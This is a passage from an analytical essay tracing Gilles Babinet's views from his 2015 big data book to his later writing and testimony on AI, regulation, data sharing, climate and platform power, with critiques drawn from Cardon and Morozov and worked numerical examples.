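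In *What algorithms dream of*, the sociologist Dominique Cardon (2015) traced the problem to the choices built into the calculations, arguing that algorithms promote particular values and a particular kind of society. Cousin describes the four methods Cardon distinguished. Websites can measure popularity by counting views, authority by counting links from other well-connected sites, and reputation by counting "likes", or they can predict what people will want from the traces they leave.

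An article with 10,000 views and five links ranks above one with 800 views and 60 links if the measure is popularity, and below it if the measure is authority. Neither ranking is wrong, but whoever chooses the measure decides what counts as important, and most readers see only the resulting list. According to Cardon's figures, fewer than 1% of those active on the web receive more than 90% of the visibility.

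Babinet could accept nearly all of this. The April report quoted the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's argument that computer code protects some values and not others, and that the public must decide whether to have a say in that choice or leave it to programmers. Babinet could add that newspaper editors also choose what people see, and that users can put pressure on companies. Cousin mentions hackers and feminists who have challenged platforms' suggestions and forced them to explain their methods. But the company remains in charge of the method after explaining it. The report opposed rigid regulation of APIs because it would slow innovation, so its practical proposals gave the public a smaller role than Lessig's argument seemed to require.

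The essayist Evgeny Morozov thought that most critics of technology companies conceded too much, since even those who disliked Google often took the market for granted. Caccamo (2016) summarises his case in *Le mirage numérique. Pour une politique du Big Data d'Evgeny Morozov*. Morozov argues that digital services expanded as public services and household incomes shrank, so health apps appear as a remedy when governments cut health spending, and online courses when they cut education budgets. People then debate how to improve the apps and lose sight of the cuts. They also struggle to imagine other ways of organising data because a few Californian companies dominate the technology.

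The April report's language fits this description rather well. The report treated trust as a condition for the success of the digital economy, defined fair dealing as an alignment of interests between individual and company, and quoted the CNIL as saying that firms could turn good privacy practices into a competitive advantage.

A right can protect people whatever the reason for creating it. Someone who uses portability to leave a bad service benefits even if legislators were thinking only of economic growth. Babinet also supported open data and public consultation on new laws, which do not depend on a market, and he later criticised the belief that the market would regulate itself. But the reason for a right matters when growth and privacy conflict, and in 2013 he put growth first.

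Morozov proposed a fairly modest remedy, a right to disconnect. The law would preserve places without connected devices and let people deal with public offices offline. A patient could then refuse a connected pill box, or apply for a benefit on paper, without losing access to the service. None of Institut Montaigne's 13 proposals for connecting France included such a right.

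## From big data to his later writing on AI

On 4 June 2025 Babinet told French deputies that AI was the greatest upheaval civilisation had ever had to face, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). He had spoken almost as strongly about digital technology in about 2016, when he described a near-break in what it is to be human. Several arguments from his 2015 book on big data reappear in his later writing on AI, often in altered form, but there is very little sign that the book influenced anyone else.

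Gilles Babinet moved gradually towards AI in his later books. His website lists a book on platforms from 2016 and *Refondre les politiques publiques avec le numérique* ("Rebuilding public policy with digital technology"), which Dunod published in 2020. In May 2023 he published *Comment les hippies, Dieu et la science ont inventé internet* ("How hippies, God and science invented the internet"), on the origins of the internet. *Green IA*, on AI and the climate, followed in 2024 and was the first of these books to mention AI in its title.

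From February 2021 he also co-chaired the CNNum with Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles. In early 2022 the council published a report on how online services compete for people's attention. In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed Babinet to a committee on generative AI. The committee reported in March 2024, but its members wrote the text jointly and it contains little about his own views. According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, the government replaced the CNNum in June 2025 and gave Babinet the new task of spreading the council's AI Cafés, public meetings about AI, across the country.

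### Machine learning and shared data

Babinet linked big data and AI most clearly in his interview with Splunk. The interview is undated but probably took place in 2023, because he mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year, and calls a 2022 EU law very recent. He presented machine learning as the next stage of big data and expected the two to merge further.

Babinet was right about the supply of data, since nobody could have trained GPT-4 without enormous quantities of text, but the method also changed. A word count of the kind Hadoop performs ignores the order of the words, so it gives the same result for "the data changes the city" and "the city changes the data", no matter how many machines run it. A language model learns to predict each word from those before it, so it can pick up which thing changes which.

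Babinet was not consistent about how much the quantity of data mattered. In the interview he pointed to a new interest in "small data", the attempt to do without huge data sets like the one behind GPT-4. At a Sciences Po seminar on 2 February 2024, he said instead that AI owed its efficiency to large masses of unsorted data. According to the session summary in Cevipof-OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), his example was that language models beat conventional weather forecasts. The summary may have compressed his words, but the example does not support the point. Google DeepMind's GraphCast had outperformed a leading conventional forecast by then, but it was not a language model, and it learned from decades of carefully ordered weather records.

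The idea Babinet carried over most directly was that value comes from combining data sources, which is what Captain Dash had sold to marketing managers. At the seminar he spoke of "welding" together the data of different companies. A steelmaker in 2030, for example, would earn much of its money from recycling and would need to follow the metal through every firm that used, scrapped and melted it. Those firms may record the same beam under different names and in different units. To connect their systems through APIs, they must agree on every field in advance, whereas a language model can often match two differently labelled columns that both hold the weight.

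But a model cannot match records that companies refuse to share. Babinet told Splunk that people working on building insulation could get plenty of satellite images, but that owners of equipment data often would not share it. He hoped the EU's Data Governance Act would change this by assuring owners that nobody would use their data against their interests. The act sets rules for neutral intermediaries but does not oblige private companies to share anything.

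They may have good reasons to refuse. Suppose a supplier makes a part for 80 euros and sells it to a carmaker for 100. Sharing its production records would save the carmaker 10 euros of waste per part, but would reveal the supplier's costs. The carmaker might then bargain the price down to 85. Together the two firms would gain 10 euros per part, but the supplier's profit would fall from 20 euros to 5. A neutral intermediary doesn't prevent this, because the customer itself exploits the information. The supplier would also need a contract that protected its price or gave it part of the saving.

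David Forest, a legal scholar at the same seminar, added that different data sets fall under different laws, and that tracing carbon through a supply chain may expose trade secrets. Babinet acknowledged that persuading companies to pool their data was a problem of behaviour as well as technology. In August 2015 he had written a column in the newspaper Les Échos whose title told readers to stop protecting their innovations and share them. He still favoured sharing in 2023, but by then he looked to European law to make it safe.

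### Climate and productivity

According to its publisher's description, Babinet's *Green IA* extends the case for data-based decisions to the environment. Climate and biodiversity depend on many factors that act at once or one after another, and Babinet argues that AI's great strength is weighing such factors cheaply. He applies this argument to sectors including transport, supply chains, agriculture and energy.

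In the Splunk interview, Babinet said that digital technology would show its real environmental benefit only once carbon had a price. He noted that the software company SAP was starting to add a carbon calculator to its supply-chain tools. A calculator shows buyers the emissions of each option, but they may ignore the figure if they pay nothing for those emissions.

Suppose a tonne of parts costs 4,000 euros to fly in and 300 to ship, and that the flight emits 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the voyage 0.2. At a carbon price of 100 euros per tonne, flying costs 4,500 euros and shipping 320. The extra cost of flying rises from 3,700 to 4,180 euros, so only buyers who value speed at an amount between those two figures would switch to shipping. Software could shift more orders by identifying those that can wait. The example supports Babinet's condition but suggests that a moderate carbon price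 would change fewer decisions than he implied.

At the seminar he made a similar argument about idle equipment. By his figures, a car is in use 6% of the time and an office 10%, and self-driving cars on subscription could be used much more. Peak demand limits the gain, however. One hundred cars used 6% of the time could in theory be replaced by six running constantly, but if 40 of the hundred owners drive at half past eight in the morning, a shared fleet needs 40 cars, and its rate of use rises only to 15%. To raise it further, people would have to share rides or travel at other times, which better data may encourage but cannot guarantee.

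He had become more sceptical about what digital technology had already achieved. The report he co-chaired in 2015 had forecast large gains for the French economy by 2020. In 2024 he told the seminar that the digital revolution had produced no visible productivity gains since the late 1990s, and that without them it was not a revolution. He thought AI might finally provide them.

The economist Céline Antonin told the same audience about two early studies. In one, generative AI raised the productivity of staff who advised small businesses by 14% in the first month, and in the other it cut the time graduates needed for writing tasks by 40%. Babinet replied that six months was too short to judge, and that the internal combustion engine had taken fifty years to spread through society. He sounded much surer in June 2025, when he told deputies that AI would bring unprecedented productivity in the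 medium term even if the technology stopped improving, though he cited no new measurements.

His later remarks on jobs were less optimistic than his 2013 forecast. At the seminar he said that studies differed on who would be affected, and that according to some, AI would affect highly qualified workers such as specialised lawyers, while delivery workers would keep their jobs for some time.

### From too much regulation to too little

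The most visible change after Babinet's 2013 attack on the CNIL was in his view of regulation. In the Splunk interview, he said that the digital economy had taken shape almost by accident, under Californian influence and in the belief that the market would regulate itself. He said this had harmed people's attention, the environment and the use of data. He welcomed the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online content, and its Digital Markets Act, which covers dominant platforms, as a first correction.

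In the same interview, Babinet also praised technology for making advertising more personal and more profitable. The profits he praised and the harm to attention come partly from the same business, because a platform funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer. He did not resolve this tension in the interview. In June 2025 he told deputies that the advertising model was the heart of the problem, because it led platforms to put traffic before the quality of debate.

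He also wanted much heavier fines. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but he thought the European Commission hesitated to use this power because it feared a confrontation with the United States. He said that shares in the largest technology companies rose on the day of a fine because investors found the amount so small. But a rise shows only that investors had expected something worse. Whether a fine deters a company depends on the profit at stake and how likely the company is to have to pay.

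Suppose a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros gains 2 billion from an unlawful practice and risks the maximum fine of 6 billion. If the chance of paying is one in two, the expected cost is 3 billion, which exceeds the gain, but if it is one in ten, the expected cost is only 600 million. Babinet's complaint about timid enforcement therefore matters at least as much as his call for larger fines.

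Part of what changed was Babinet's target. In 2013 he was attacking a French regulator for holding back French jobs, and in 2025 he was mainly attacking American platforms. He still worried about the burden on small firms. At the seminar he said that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had sound foundations, but that the cost of compliance for very small companies had reduced the EU's GDP by 1%. That would be about 170 billion euros, and the summary includes no calculation to support his claim.

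Babinet's remedies changed less than his tone. The 2015 report had already proposed data portability and legal conditions for the use of APIs. On 2 June 2025, under oath before an Assemblée nationale inquiry into TikTok, Babinet said that platforms made both portability and access to APIs very difficult in practice. Jean Cattan, the CNNum's secretary general, testified beside him. Cattan wanted portability to be a duty of companies, not merely a right that users could invoke, and he wanted the state to open dominant networks to other providers. The council was therefore prepared to intervene much further than in 2015, when the report had opposed rigid regulation of APIs.

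Two days later Babinet proposed that users should be able to choose the algorithm that ranks what they see, as they can on Mastodon and Bluesky, two smaller social networks. One person might sort posts by date and another by how many trusted sources link to them. This would meet part of Cardon's objection to rankings that companies control. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer a ranking that does not rely on profiling, but they do not have to accept rankings made by others. Many users might never change the default. Vincent Champain, head of the think tank Observatoire du long terme, told the same session that alternatives such as Bluesky struggled to attract the public.

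Babinet admitted to the deputies that he had made an "erreur de jugement" (error of judgement) in long believing that the internet would strengthen democracy. He traced his change of mind to events around the start of the 2010s, although in about 2016 he was still presenting an online consultation as a model. He still supported citizens' participation, and wanted independent groups of citizens to monitor the state's algorithms, find faults and correct biases. He pointed out that people already distrusted Parcoursup, which handles applications to higher education, even though it used no AI. In July 2025, Agnoux, Theuret and colleagues included him among the contributors to their report on AI in public services, *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle*.

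These citizens' groups would fill a gap in the 2015 plan for a unified government database. But if they consisted only of volunteers, they would represent the country no better than the online consultation did. They would also need access to the programs and their data, because they couldn't measure bias without it.

Babinet trusted law more than corporate ethics. At the seminar he argued that a company's ethics committee would never go beyond the company's interests. He himself had sat on the ethics and scientific committee of Epidemium, which Roche helped fund.

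Babinet remained wary of using the state to build European competitors. In 2015, Institut Montaigne had wanted to make France a leader in the digital revolution, but by 2025 he thought it was too late to challenge existing social networks and search engines, and cited the failure of the French search engine Qwant. He thought AI might create an opening for new kinds of networks, but Europe would first need to unify its capital markets and its rules. Doctolib, a French company that arranges medical appointments, had to start from nothing in Germany after succeeding at home.

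### How others used the book

Other writers used the book mainly as a reference on big data. Ducrot took the three Vs from it, and Coutellec and Weil-Dubuc disputed the promise of its subtitle. In 2019 an Institut Montaigne study cited it as a clear historical account, in a discussion of algorithms that predict behaviour and win at games. This is the closest link between the book and AI in anyone else's work, but the study used the book as a source on history. Babinet had worked with the institute for years, so its praise was not independent.

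The policies he supported are not evidence of the book's influence either. The EU adopted a right to data portability in 2016, but the Commission had proposed it in January 2012, three years before the book appeared. Babinet could also reach ministers and officials directly through his public posts and his work for Institut Montaigne, so it is very hard to isolate any effect of a book for general readers.

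Published descriptions of the book do not mention systems that write text or act by themselves, or the possibility that people might lose control of AI. These descriptions are short and may omit subjects the book covers, and even if the book never discusses loss of control, Babinet may still have thought it possible. At the 2024 seminar he said that science fiction, particularly Isaac Asimov's robot stories, haunted regulators and tempted them to regulate through ethics. He was criticising their method and did not estimate the danger. In June 2025 the dangers he described to deputies were mainly disinformation, polarised debate and growing distrust of the state, which can all arise while people remain fully in control of the technology.
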